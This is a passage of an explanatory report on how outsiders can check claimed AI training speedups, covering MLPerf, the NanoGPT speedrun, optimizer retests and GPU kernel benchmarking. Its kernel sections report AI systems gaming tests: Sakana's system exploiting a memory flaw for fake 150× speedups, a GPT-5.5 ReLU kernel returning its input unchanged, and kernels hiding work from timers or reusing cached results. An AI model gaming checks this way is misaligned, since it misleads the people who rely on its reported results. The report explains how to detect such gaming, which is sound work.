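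The benchmark covers "only a small slice of the full end-to-end training", according to MLCommons (2026). Entrants begin with a trained copy of the model that MLCommons has trained for another 50 steps to adapt it to a different tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Without this preparation, tokens crowded onto some of the model's experts for about half of the benchmark, which does not happen during most of a long run. Entrants then train on C4, a public collection of web text, until the loss reaches 3.6. Each batch must contain at least 15,360 sequences of 4,096 tokens, because DeepSeek's batches reached that size.

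MLCommons doesn't give the slice as a percentage, but one can estimate it. The winning run used 276 chip-hours. If each chip ran at 1,648 trillion FLOP per second, the record that Nvidia reported for this model in July, and each token took 250 billion FLOP, the run processed about 6.5 billion tokens. That is about 100 batches, or 0.04% of the 14.8 trillion tokens in DeepSeek's pre-training. At the same speed, the 8,192 chips would need a little over three days to process all 14.8 trillion.

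The hardware and software also differ from DeepSeek's. GB300s are a generation newer than H800s, and Nvidia lists several software improvements for this round that each made training 4 to 8% faster. Nvidia also used 8-bit numbers for attention, which DeepSeek had kept at higher precision. The benchmark measures how fast a 2026 system can train a model of this design, so it provides no evidence about whether DeepSeek's original run took 2.664 million GPU-hours.

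Outsiders can also use results for different cluster sizes to check whether a faster run used more compute. In MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Supplemental Discussion* (2026), a collection of statements by entrants, CoreWeave reports training times of 5.54 minutes on 2,048 chips, 3.09 on 4,096 and 2.02 on 8,192, and describes the scaling as near-linear. But four times as many chips made the run only 2.7 times as fast, so the largest cluster used 46% more chip-time than the smallest to reach the same loss.

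Wccftech lists a training time of 3.34 minutes for 8,192 GB200s, which makes the GB300 entry 1.65 times as fast. Nvidia submitted the GB200 result and CoreWeave submitted the GB300 result, so part of the speedup may come from differences in software and networking rather than the chips.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun fixes the hardware and lets competitors change nearly everything else, unlike the Closed division of MLPerf, which fixes the method and allows any hardware. Competitors use eight H100s to train a language model as fast as possible to a loss of 3.28 on held-out text from FineWeb, a public web dataset (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024, *Modded-NanoGPT*). The starting point was a copy of GPT-2's smallest version, with 124 million parameters, which took 45 minutes to reach that loss.

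Competitors may change the model's design, the optimizer, the batch size and the precision, but not the streams of training and validation tokens. In January 2025, when the record was about 3 minutes, one competitor reached an equivalent result in 2.77 minutes with a more efficient tokenizer. The run doesn't count as a record because changing the tokenizer changes the token streams.

Competitors have to submit logs from enough runs to show, at p < 0.01, that the average loss is no higher than 3.28. If the true average were above that target, results this good would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The organisers waive this requirement for changes that only make the code faster, since these should not affect the loss.

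The waiver led to an error. Records 22 to 25 changed only the code, so nobody had to test their loss. The holder of record 24 later found that some of them only got down to an average loss of 3.281. Keller Jordan, the organiser, had probably caused this by changing how numbers were rounded when he retimed record 21 with a newer version of PyTorch. He let the four records stand because the record holders were probably not at fault and could easily have fixed the problem. Each record had improved the time by less than 3%, and two by less than 0.5%. When improvements are that small, an outsider should check the loss even if a change looks harmless.

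Jordan also had to revise the timing rules. Until record 21, the first ten steps weren't timed, and competitors could use a compiler option that saved about 3 seconds of training but took about 25 minutes beforehand. He replaced the ten free steps with an untimed warm-up on dummy data and banned the option. Under the new rules, the time for record 21 rose from 2.933 to 2.997 minutes, and with newer PyTorch it was 3.014. Anyone comparing records across this change has to use the retimed figure, because the code itself had not become slower.

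By May 2025, competitors in the NanoGPT speedrun had set 21 records and cut the time from 45 to about 3 minutes, according to *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), which tested whether AI agents could reproduce those improvements. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the time plateaued until July, then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds by October. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities, counted 77 records by March 2026, the latest at 1.43 minutes. In June 2026, Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* reported that its automated research system had beaten the previous best on benchmarks including the speedrun.

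At $24 an hour, a hundred runs of 1.43 minutes cost less than $60, plus compilation time. The code is also public, so these are some of the easiest speedup claims in AI to check. Even in public code, though, errors can take a long time to find. METR describes a setting that the compiled program had silently ignored for months before an AI agent noticed.

The record fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes in 22 months, a speedup of 31×. That figure overstates the algorithmic progress made in those months, because much of it reflects how outdated the 45-minute baseline was. METR classified the records by the origin of their main idea and found that ideas taken directly from existing papers and software contributed 6.7×, adapted ideas 3.0×, and ideas invented for the speedrun only 1.6×. METR also cites two analyses that start from the original GPT-2 of 2019, and both find that the compute needed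 for this task fell by only about 1.6 to 1.7× a year.

### Do the gains survive in larger models?

Eight chips are enough for these tests because the models are small, often a thousand times smaller than commercial ones. When people have tried the same method at two model sizes, the speedup has often been smaller for the larger model.

| Method | Gain in a small model | Gain in a larger model |
|---|---|---|
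| Speedrun code of October 2024 | 3.4–3.8× (124 million parameters) | 2.5× (1.5 billion) |
| Speedrun code of January 2025 | 15× (124 million) | 12× (350 million) |
| Muon optimizer against tuned AdamW | about 1.3× (130 million) | about 1.1× (1.2 billion) |

The first two rows come from the record lists and a scaling test by Jordan and colleagues. The comparisons are rough. For example, the 2.5× is a saving in cost for the same score on a common-sense reasoning test, while the other speedrun figures are based on the time to reach a fixed loss. Jordan and colleagues also scaled up the code without much further tuning, which may explain some of the decline.

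Wen and colleagues made a much more careful comparison. Published claims for the optimizers they discuss include speedups of 2× for Sophia, MARS and Muon, equivalent to halving the training compute, and 3× for Dion. The researchers trained models of 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters, with between 20 and 160 tokens per parameter. In the smaller experiments, they tuned each optimizer by changing one setting at a time, keeping the new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeating the process until no change helped.

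That search took too much compute to repeat for every 1.2-billion-parameter run, so they predicted the best settings from the trend in smaller models. They checked the prediction with one full search for AdamW at that size, and the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best.

To express a lower loss as a speedup, Wen and colleagues fitted a curve to AdamW's loss at different amounts of data. From the curve they read off how many tokens AdamW would need to match the new optimizer:

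speedup = tokens AdamW would need / tokens the new optimizer used

Of the published claims, the 1.4× speedup for Soap was closest to the measurements. Soap's developers had tuned the AdamW baseline separately. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon and a simpler AdamW variant each still had a 1.1× speedup, but neither speedup led to a better average score on ten standard tests.

Wen and colleagues extend the fitted curves to 7 billion parameters and predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW when each is trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The prediction is based on 16 runs with models of at most 1.2 billion parameters. It is doubtful that it applies to the whole family, because the 2026 sequel found a gain of 20–30% for a newer variant. METR notes that developers of much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, have adopted Muon. They presumably found it worthwhile, but their adoption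 doesn't show how much compute it saved.

Small tests can also underestimate a speedup. METR cites a finding by Gundlach and colleagues that the most valuable algorithmic improvements, such as the transformer, save more compute as models grow. Testing such an improvement only at 100 million parameters would understate its benefit to larger models. The best an outsider can do is measure the gain at three or four model sizes and report the trend. If the gain falls steadily with size, nobody should apply the small-model figure to a commercial model.

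### Success, failure and borrowed chips

A successful rerun shows that the released code can produce the speedup on that hardware, at that scale and against that baseline, but not that the developer's own run went as described. The comparison also covers only times and losses. Repeating a run bit for bit is a separate and much stricter test.

A failed rerun is harder to interpret. Arunachalam and colleagues tell users that a throughput well below AMD's points to a wrong setting or faulty hardware, and they will often be right. A tester can rule out many of these problems by first matching the published baseline. If the baseline runs at its published speed and only the new method falls short over enough runs, then most likely either the announcement left out something important or the speedup doesn't carry over to the test conditions.

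A failure to reproduce a speedup is most informative when the tester finds its cause. Sophia's developers had properly tuned AdamW's learning rate, but Wen and colleagues found no significant speedup for Sophia in models below about 500 million parameters. They traced the discrepancy to the original code, which didn't fully shuffle the training data. AdamW's best learning rate is much lower on incompletely shuffled data, so the original comparison was fair for that code but didn't apply to normal training.

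Two careful retests can also disagree because they used different chips. In 2025, Semenov and colleagues compared many of the same optimizers as Wen and colleagues. They ranked MARS and AdEMAMix above Muon, while Wen and colleagues found Muon clearly faster than MARS. Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement largely to batch size. They needed batches of at least 400,000 tokens to keep their 128 TPUs fully occupied. Semenov and colleagues appear to have used one to eight H100s, and did their most thorough tuning with batches of 100,000 tokens or fewer. MARS and AdEMAMix reduce noise in the gradients, which helps most with small batches. Google's loan of the TPUs may therefore have unintentionally favored Muon.

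A vendor who lends chips to promote them has more ways to influence the result. It can offer the chip and cluster size on which its software performs best, and supply settings its engineers spent months refining. AMD's instructions, for instance, include a tuned settings file for each chip and a script that adjusts the machine before training. Using these is reasonable for reproducing AMD's score, but comparing the tuned chips with another company's chips at default settings would be very unfair. For one family of models, Khandelwal and colleagues found that good settings alone made training 4.3 times as fast on average as the defaults. Vendors also choose which MLPerf benchmarks to enter, and AMD entered only two in v5.1.

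The *Benchmark Overview* from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States defines a baseline category for "out-of-the-box" performance. In this category, vendors may change compiler options and substitute some libraries, but may alter the source code only where it would not otherwise run. Someone borrowing a vendor's hardware can insist on a similar run before the vendor's engineers start tuning, and publish both the untuned and tuned results. It also helps to choose the model, batch size and number of chips before seeing any timings, and to repeat at least one of the comparisons on rented chips.

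## Testing released kernels and their effect on a whole run

Retraining a model takes many chip-hours and tests everything in a new method at once. If the developer credits the speedup to better kernels and has published the kernels' source code, an outsider can test each kernel separately, often within minutes on one rented GPU. If the source is unpublished, someone has to reimplement the kernel first. The outsider measures how much faster the kernel is than existing code, then works out how much of a training run it affects.

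Much of the public evidence concerns kernels written by AI systems. They are usually tested on KernelBench, a collection of 250 problems from researchers at Stanford University. Each problem is to write a faster replacement for a piece of PyTorch code, which ranges from a single operation (Level 1) to a complete model architecture (Level 3). Most solutions use CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs, or Triton, a simpler language based on Python.

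### Correct output

The tester first runs the new kernel and a trusted reference on the same inputs and compares the outputs. Correct kernels rarely match the reference exactly, because adding numbers in a different order changes the rounding, so the tester has to allow a small difference, called the tolerance. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) found in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* that KernelBench's tolerance is far too generous for some problems. One problem asks for a softmax, which turns each row of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1. Each row has 393,216 numbers, so a typical correct value is about 0.0000025, but the tolerance in BF16 is 0.01, so a kernel that outputs only zeros passes. The same was true of 4 of the 60 problems they examined.

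They replaced this check with several others. One measures the error relative to the size of the correct values, and another measures how much of the output the kernel writes. They also test any property of the result that the mathematics guarantees, such as the rows of a softmax adding up to 1.

A narrow choice of inputs can also let a wrong kernel pass. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves all others unchanged. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a ReLU kernel by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that returned its input unchanged. The benchmark used only inputs between 0 and 1, so the kernel passed, with an apparent speedup of 374×. Zhang and colleagues now repeat every test with the inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. Multiplying by −1 catches most shortcuts of this kind, and multiplying by 3 and 0.01 catches kernels that lose accuracy when numbers are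 large or close to zero.

Training code may also call a kernel with different batch sizes and text lengths, so the tester should try input shapes that the kernel's developer didn't use. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, optimized kernels for one shape and then timed them on others. Performance got worse for two simple operations, but the speedup persisted for a block of an image-recognition model. Changing only the shape would not have caught the ReLU shortcut, because that kernel did the real computation for any shape other than the benchmark's. The tester therefore also needs to try new input values at the advertised shape.

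### Fair timing

PyTorch normally runs in "eager" mode, which launches a separate kernel for each operation. Its built-in compiler, torch.compile, can fuse operations automatically, and anyone can turn it on. Agarwal and colleagues measured each new kernel against the fastest PyTorch version. The compiler cut the time to look up entries in a table, a common operation in recommendation systems, from 0.182 to 0.044 milliseconds. A new kernel three times as fast as eager mode would take 0.061 milliseconds, so it would be slower than the compiled version.

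The new kernel and the baseline must also use the same precision. Recent Nvidia chips have a mode called TF32, which rounds 32-bit inputs so that matrix multiplications can run on faster circuits. One line of code turns it on in PyTorch. If the new kernel uses this mode and the baseline doesn't, the measured speedup comes from the chip. A kernel gains a similar unfair advantage if it secretly converts 32-bit numbers to 16 bits and back.

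The main processor submits work to the GPU and then carries on, so a timer that doesn't wait for the GPU to finish records little more than the time needed to submit the job. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), an Nvidia benchmark, uses GPU timers and does ten warm-up runs before measuring, because the first runs often include one-off work such as compilation. It then times three series of 50 runs. Before each run, it clears the chip's cache, a small fast memory that might still hold data from the previous run, and copies the inputs to new addresses. It also locks the chip's clock speed. Agarwal and colleagues wrongly withdrew a real speedup because their timing loop let the GPU idle between runs, which slowed its clock.

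Very short kernels are hard to time accurately because the fixed time needed to launch a kernel can make up most of the measurement. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, a revision of the benchmark, enlarged many problems for this reason. ReLU, for example, had taken 0.013 milliseconds. The problems in the first two levels are now meant to take between 1 and 15 milliseconds on an H100.

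Even careful timing can miss some of a kernel's work. Lin and colleagues flagged 14.5% of the submissions from their own AI kernel optimizer for exploiting flaws in the test. Some kernels did their work on a second queue that the timer didn't cover. Others saved the result during the correctness check and returned the saved copy during the timed run. A kernel can also pass by returning results that an earlier computation left in memory. To catch this, the tester should run the new kernel before the reference at least once, and overwrite the output memory with meaningless values beforehand.

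Mistakes in testing can hide real speedups as well as create false ones. Agarwal and colleagues found ten measurement errors in their own work, two of which had hidden genuine results. In one case they had given the reference and the new kernel different random weights, which made three correct kernels seem to be wrong by 140%. They found four of the ten errors by running a hand-written kernel, already known to be good, through the whole test. Any outsider can run the same check before accusing a developer of a false claim.

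### The roofline bound

Physics provides a further check, which requires no GPU. A kernel has to do its arithmetic and also move data between the chip's main memory and its arithmetic units. The chip can do both at once, so the shortest possible time is the longer of the two:

shortest time = max(FLOP / peak FLOP per second, bytes moved / memory bandwidth)

Engineers call this the roofline bound. Stanford's example is the multiplication of two BF16 matrices, each with 4,096 rows and columns, on an H100:

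arithmetic: 2 × 4,096³ / 990 trillion FLOP per second ≈ 0.14 milliseconds

memory: 3 × 4,096² × 2 bytes / 3.35 trillion bytes per second ≈ 0.03 milliseconds

The factor of 3 counts reading the two inputs and writing the result. The arithmetic takes longer than these transfers, so no kernel can do this multiplication in under 0.14 milliseconds. If someone reports 0.05 milliseconds, the timer is wrong or the kernel skipped some of the work. A time almost equal to the bound is also worth checking, because the bound assumes that the arithmetic units are never idle.

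Dividing the baseline's time by the bound gives the largest possible speedup, much as 1/MFU does for a whole run. KernelBench's enlarged ReLU problem has 4,096 × 393,216 values of four bytes each. Reading and writing them all moves 12.9 billion bytes, which takes at least 3.8 milliseconds on an H100. PyTorch takes about 7 milliseconds, so a kernel that reads and writes every value could be at most 1.8 times as fast on that chip. GPT-5.5's 374× speedup was impossible because it was about 200 times that limit.

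A legitimate kernel can run in less time than the bound if the tester has overestimated the necessary work. One of the speedups that Agarwal and colleagues verified comes from a matrix multiplication in which half of the result is always zero. PyTorch computes the whole result and then discards that half, while the new kernel never computes it. Lin and colleagues therefore treat a time below the bound as a reason to inspect both the kernel and the bound.

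They also compared each kernel's speedup over PyTorch with its distance from the physical limit and found almost no correlation (0.10). A kernel can be 10 times faster than PyTorch and still take more than 10 times as long as the hardware requires. In such cases, the speedup is large mainly because the PyTorch baseline is slow.

### Sakana AI's hundredfold speedups

In February 2025 the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system in which language models write CUDA kernels, a program tests them, and the models then try to improve on the fastest. The company claimed that common PyTorch operations ran 10 to 100 times faster, as Halfacree (2025) reported in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. The technical report, *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), gave a median speedup of only 1.34× over all 250 KernelBench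 problems, but it also listed gains of 50× or more for a few operations.

Sakana released about 30,000 kernels with their recorded speedups, including about 17,000 that had passed its correctness test. This let outsiders run the kernels themselves, and users of the social network X soon did. Sakana had listed one kernel as 150 times faster than PyTorch, but outsiders measured it as 3 times slower.

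The fault was in how Sakana's test program used memory. The program ran the PyTorch reference first, then released the memory that held the correct result without erasing it. The new kernel received the same block of memory for its own output. If it wrote little or nothing there, the reference's answer stayed in place, and the program compared the correct answer with itself. A kernel that did almost no work could therefore pass the test with a very short running time.

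Running the new kernel before the reference exposed the fault. Memory then held no correct answer for the kernel to reuse, and its output was wrong.

Sakana acknowledged the problem within days. In a statement quoted in Halfacree's update of 24 February, the company said that its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code", along with other ways to exploit the benchmark's tasks. It apologized to readers and promised to revise the paper. According to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, which summarizes an article in Nikkei Asia, Ha said that preliminary results put the improvement closer to 10% to 100%, or speedups of 1.1× to 2×. One version of the technical report still lists the gains of 50× or more, although it describes the exploit and thanks the X user main_horse for helping to find it.

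Such loopholes can inflate an average speedup. In Sakana's follow-up paper of September 2025, Lange and colleagues ran a newer version of the system on 200 KernelBench problems and got an average speedup of 3.13×. The average fell to 1.49× when they excluded the problems with known flaws, which had produced false speedups of 50× to 120×.

The press also overstated the original claim. Techmeme's headline refers to speeding up "training by 100x", but Sakana had tested only the forward pass, for models already in use. It hadn't measured the backward pass, which accounts for about two-thirds of the compute in training. In the follow-up, the best gain on the forward pass was 2.5×, and the backward pass was much harder to speed up.

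Researchers who still use Sakana's collection now screen it first. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) describes how its researchers screen kernels for 59 problems. They start with the fastest supposedly correct kernel, check whether it games the test or merely calls PyTorch, and move on to the next fastest if it does. This order makes sense because false results are likely to be among the highest scores.

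### KernelBench under stricter tests

By 2026 language models had become much better at writing kernels, and two studies checked how much of the apparent speedup was real. Zhang and colleagues, who work at Meta and Stanford, tested seven models on all three levels of KernelBench, using H200 chips. Each model had five attempts at each problem, and the fastest correct kernel counted. Under the usual rules, GPT-5.5 did best, with an average speedup of 1.43×. With TF32 turned on in the baseline and the additional input tests, its average fell to 0.88×, which means its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. Under these stricter conditions, no model averaged above 1× at any level.

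The fairer baseline lowered GPT-5.5's average at both levels, but the additional inputs mattered mainly at Level 1. At Level 2, where most problems chain several operations together, the baseline alone cut the average from 1.67× to 0.88×, and the additional inputs then lowered it only to 0.85×. At Level 1, where problems are single operations and easier to fake, the additional inputs cut it from 1.37× to 1.17×, and the fairer baseline then lowered it to 0.90×.

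Zhang and colleagues also dropped three problems in which the correct answer is always zero. For these, a model can legitimately write a kernel that just returns zeros, which passes every correctness test with a "speedup" of 30× to 200× but is useless for training.

The low average depends on the number format. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the tests in BF16, GPT-5.5 averaged 1.63× at Level 2. Their explanation is that matrix multiplications run faster in BF16, so memory traffic takes up a larger share of the time, and fused kernels are best at reducing that traffic. Large training runs commonly use BF16 or lower precision, so the 0.88× may be too pessimistic for them. But the benchmark covers only the forward pass, and the researchers warn that their findings may not apply to training.

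Agarwal and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 and several smaller open models on single operations. After they removed the four problems with the faulty tolerance, 56 remained. GPT-5.6 wrote correct kernels for 51 of them, and 22 kernels were verifiably faster than PyTorch, with a median speedup of 1.235× and a maximum of 3.06×. (The study gives the same share of faster kernels before and after verification, although the researchers withdrew three speedups on retiming, so the count may be off by a few.)

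Two false results went undetected at first. One kernel computed the softmax over pieces of 1,024 numbers instead of whole rows, so each row added up to 384 instead of 1. It scored 1.74×, and the researchers considered it their best result for two days. The other scored 283× but wrote only 0.3% of its output. The roofline bound shows why the researchers became suspicious of the 283× score. Reading and writing this softmax's data moves 6.4 billion bytes, which takes 4.3 milliseconds at the 1.5 trillion bytes per second they consider achievable on their A100s. For a 283× speedup to be real, PyTorch would have had to take at least 1.2 seconds. The 1.74× result was more dangerous because no physical limit ruled it out.

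At first sight the studies disagree about whether AI-written kernels beat PyTorch, but they differ in several ways.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Agarwal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Best model tested | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 |
| Problems | 247, from all three levels | 56 single operations |
| Precision | 32-bit with TF32 | BF16 |
| PyTorch baseline | Eager mode | Fastest of eager and compiled |
| Chip | H200 | A100 |
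| Kernels in the average | All correct kernels | Only the 22 that were faster |
| Average speedup | 0.88× (geometric mean) | 1.235× (median) |

Most of the gap comes from which kernels are included in the average. Suppose the 22 faster kernels in the September study all had a speedup of 1.235×, and the other 29 correct ones ran at 0.7 times PyTorch's speed (an invented figure). The geometric mean over all 51 would be 0.89×, almost the same as in the July study.

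Precision explains little here, though it made a large difference at Level 2. The September study used only Level 1 problems, and at that level GPT-5.5 averaged 0.90× in both formats. The shares of successful kernels are also fairly close. GPT-5.5 beat eager PyTorch on 52% of the Level 1 problems, and GPT-5.6 beat the stronger baseline on 39%.

The July average is the better guide for someone who would install every correct kernel without timing it. A sensible engineer would time them all and keep PyTorch wherever it is faster. With the September results, that would give a geometric mean speedup of about 1.09× across the 56 problems, again assuming each successful kernel had the median speedup. Neither average is weighted by how often a real model uses each operation.

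### From one kernel to the whole run

Suppose a training step takes time T, and a fraction f of that time goes to an operation that a new kernel makes s times as fast. The rest of the step still takes (1 − f) × T, and the operation now takes f × T / s. Dividing the old time by the new time gives

overall speedup = 1 / (1 − f + f / s)

and the share of time saved is

time saved = f × (1 − 1/s)

This is Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967. If a kernel is 1.235 times as fast and its operation takes 3% of the original run time, the whole run takes 0.6% less time. If the operation takes 40%, the saving is 7.6%. (Agarwal and colleagues give 9% for this second case, apparently by mistake.) Even an infinitely fast kernel can't bring the overall speedup above 1 / (1 − f), where f is the operation's share of the original run time.

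If a developer says that new kernels alone made training S times as fast, an outsider can also use Amdahl's law to infer that the operations those kernels replaced must have taken at least 1 − 1/S of the old run time. That is at least half of the run for a twofold speedup and at least 99% for a hundredfold speedup.

To find f, the tester runs the model with a profiler, a tool that records how long each kernel takes. Agarwal and colleagues profiled seven workloads on A100s. When they ran two transformers, with 14 billion and 70 billion parameters, to generate text, 80% and 86% of the time went to Nvidia's matrix multiplication library and FlashAttention. They classed both as already optimal. Simpler operations that a new kernel might improve took 17% of the time in the smaller model and 9% in the larger one, because large matrix multiplications take up most of the time in larger models.

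Recommendation systems leave more room. In a model called DLRM, which ranks items for a user, 58.2% of the time went to operations that new kernels might improve. Agarwal and colleagues wrote 12 test problems for this type of model, and GPT-5.6's kernels were faster on 5 of them, or 41.7%, with a median speedup of 1.552×. They estimated the total saving by multiplying:

58.2% × 41.7% × (1 − 1/1.552) = 8.63%

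The table below gives the results of the same calculation for transformers. The third column shows the result if the replaceable operations took no time. The fourth uses the success rate and speedup from the recommender problems, as the study's own table does. The last column uses the KernelBench figures (39.3% and 1.235×), which seem more suitable for transformers.

| Workload | Replaceable share of time | Largest possible speedup | Time saved, recommender rates | Time saved, KernelBench rates |
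|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70-billion-parameter transformer, generating text | 8.9% | 1.10× | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| 14-billion-parameter transformer, generating text | 16.8% | 1.20× | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| 14-billion-parameter transformer, training | 16.1% | 1.19× | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| DLRM, training | 41.9% | 1.72× | 6.2% | – |
| DLRM, ranking items | 58.2% | 2.39× | 8.6% | – |

The last column matches the study's summary that transformers have roughly 1% to gain. The 8.63% for recommenders averages very different outcomes, because a single lookup kernel takes 37.4% of the model's time. The total saving is about 16% if a new version of that kernel succeeds with the median speedup, but only about 3% if it fails. Anyone planning to speed up this model should test that kernel before relying on the average.

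The study's only transformer training profile is less typical of large runs. Matrix multiplication and attention took 64.4% of the time, and the optimizer took 18.2%. The researchers consider the optimizer step impossible to improve because it has to read each parameter and its gradient and write the new value. For 14.7 billion parameters, that means moving 88 billion bytes, which should take 59 milliseconds at the achievable memory speed. They measured the step at 56 milliseconds.

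If the optimizer's 56 milliseconds were 18.2% of the step, the whole step took about 0.31 seconds. An A100 running at its peak rate could train on only about 1,100 tokens in that time. Commercial developers update the parameters once every few million tokens and often divide the update among many chips, so the optimizer should take a much smaller share of their time. Excluding the optimizer from this profile would raise the replaceable share from 16% to about 20%, and the likely saving from 1.2% to 1.5%. Traffic between servers, which a test on one machine leaves out, would reduce the saving.

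Amdahl's law assumes that a new kernel leaves the rest of the run unchanged, which isn't always true. A kernel that needs less memory may let the developer use larger batches or skip operations that were being repeated to save memory, and the run then gains more than the formula predicts. This may partly explain why the rescaling kernel that Hagemann and colleagues tested had such a large effect on MFU. The run can also gain less than predicted if the new kernel needs more memory, as 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels in the July study did compared with PyTorch. And if the chip has to wait for data from another server anyway, a faster kernel only makes it wait longer.

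### AlphaEvolve and the 1% saving

Google DeepMind has published both a kernel speedup and its effect on a commercial training run. In May 2025 it announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which its Gemini models propose changes to a program and automatic tests select the best versions. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into smaller pieces, which made a kernel used in training Gemini 23% faster. According to the company, this reduced Gemini's training time by 1%.

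From these two numbers an outsider can infer how much of the run the kernel took up:

f = 1% / (1 − 1/1.23) ≈ 5.3%

If "23% faster" means that the kernel takes 23% less time, the kernel's share of training time is 4.3%. The 1% saving is probably rounded, and a true value between 0.5 and 1.5% would put the share between about 2 and 8%. Any share in that range is plausible for one kernel in a large model, so the two figures are consistent. But Google supplied both, and it hasn't published a profile of the training run that outsiders could use to check them.

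The 1% from the September study depends on Agarwal and colleagues' assumption that nobody could improve the matrix multiplications, but AlphaEvolve sped up exactly that kind of operation. Its result is a reason to test the assumption on each platform. It doesn't show that Nvidia's library has similar room for improvement, because Google trains Gemini on its own TPUs with its own kernels. If matrix multiplications took 80% of a transformer's training time, making all of them 23% faster would shorten the run by 15%.

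A 1% saving can be worth a lot of money. In the 44-day example with 8,960 TPUs, it would free about 95,000 chip-hours. For a forecaster, it is still only a 1.01× speedup, and it counts as better use of the chips because the model needs as much training compute as before.

### Testing the kernel inside the training code

The most direct check on such a calculation is to install the kernel in the complete program and time the whole program. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) does this for software that serves language models to users. It calls each new kernel as the deployed software would, and measures the delay before the first token, the time per further token and the accuracy of the model's answers. The timer runs as a separate process, so the kernel can't tamper with it. A trick that makes a kernel look faster in an isolated test, such as hiding work on a second queue, doesn't help here, because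 the user's answer still has to wait for that work.

To check a training claim, the tester would install the kernels in public training code and compare throughput with and without them, using the same batch size and number of chips. The test has to include the backward pass. If the new kernels round differently, the tester also has to compare how long training takes to reach the target with and without them.

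Suppose a kernel is 1.5 times as fast in isolation and its operation takes 12% of a step. Amdahl's law then predicts a 4% saving in step time. If the tester measures 4%, the kernel's speedup and its share of the run are both probably right. If the saving is only 1%, the kernel may be slower at the shapes that training uses, or its work may have overlapped with communication. A 10% saving is more than the kernel's speedup can explain, so the tester should look for another change, such as a larger batch that the freed memory made possible.

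## Rewriting kernels from a description

Testing a kernel requires its code, but developers often publish only a description. In December 2024, *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* described the custom kernels behind the 54-day run in a few pages of text and diagrams, and DeepSeek released code for them about two months later. Some developers never release theirs. An outsider can still write new kernels from the description, which is called reimplementation, and measure how fast a model trains with them.

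### From a paper to a training step

The work has five steps.

1. Extract the specification. For each kernel, list the operation, the shapes of its inputs and outputs, the number format of every value and whatever else the chip does at the same time. Mark each item that the paper leaves out, because the outsider will have to guess it.
2. Write a slow version in ordinary PyTorch at high precision. It serves as the trusted reference.
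3. Write the fast version and compare its outputs with the reference. Then train a small model with each version and compare the losses, because small rounding errors can add up over many steps.
4. Tune the fast version for the chip. The programmer varies the size of the pieces into which the kernel cuts each matrix, for example, and keeps the fastest setting.
5. Insert the kernels into complete training code and measure tokens per second per chip, on enough servers to include the traffic between them.

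One GPU is enough for the first four steps if the kernel only does arithmetic. A kernel that moves data between servers needs several servers from the start.

### What DeepSeek's kernels had to do

DeepSeek-V3 needed unusual code for three jobs: multiplying matrices in FP8, moving tokens between experts, and scheduling the work so that chips seldom waited.

FP8 numbers have few digits and a narrow range, so software multiplies each group of values by a scaling factor that fits the largest one into that range. A single very large value can then push the rest of its group towards zero. DeepSeek limited this effect by using small groups, with 128 values per group for each token's intermediate results and blocks of 128 × 128 for the parameters.

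Adding up the products also loses precision. Each entry in the result is a sum of thousands of products, and the H800's matrix units keep the running total to only about 14 bits. When DeepSeek tested sums of 4,096 products, the largest error was nearly 2%. Its kernel therefore moves the partial sum after every 128 products to the chip's ordinary arithmetic units, which add it to a 32-bit total. Two groups of threads take turns, one multiplying while the other moves its sums, so that the matrix units stay busy.

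An outsider who overlooked the transfers would write a fast but inaccurate kernel, while one who included them but missed the alternation would write an accurate kernel that keeps stopping. DeepSeek itself measured accuracy by training loss, which stayed within 0.25% of the BF16 loss in two test models.

The communication kernels send each token to the chip in the same position on the target server, which forwards it to the chip that holds the expert. Separate groups of threads handle sending, forwarding and receiving, and the kernels shift threads to whichever job has the most work. DeepSeek wrote some of the instructions in PTX, Nvidia's low-level language, and had a program search for the size of data chunk that least disturbed the arithmetic on the rest of the chip. Its report describes the search but doesn't give the resulting size.

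DualPipe, DeepSeek's pipeline schedule, ran over 16 groups of chips. It overlaps a forward pass with a backward pass by splitting both into pieces and interleaving them. The forward pieces are attention, sending tokens to experts, expert computation, and collecting the results. It splits the backward pass more finely.

The report gives formulas for the time that chips spend idle because the pipeline is filling or draining. Suppose a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, and half of it goes to the gradients of the parameters. With 16 groups, the simplest schedule in the comparison leaves each chip idle for the length of 45 forward passes per training step:

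simple schedule: (16 − 1) × (1 + 2) = 45

earlier improved schedule (ZB1P): (16 − 1) × (1 + 2 − 2) = 15

DualPipe: (16/2 − 1) × (3 + 2 − 3) = 14

The first 3 in the last line is the time for a paired forward and backward pass if pairing saves no time. Under that assumption, DualPipe is barely faster than ZB1P, so nearly all of its advantage must come from hiding communication. A programmer who reproduced the order of the passes but not the overlap within each pair would miss most of the speedup.

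### The code DeepSeek released

DeepSeek published a series of libraries over five days in late February 2025. Four of them correspond to parts of the V3 system, but none is exactly the code used in the original training run.

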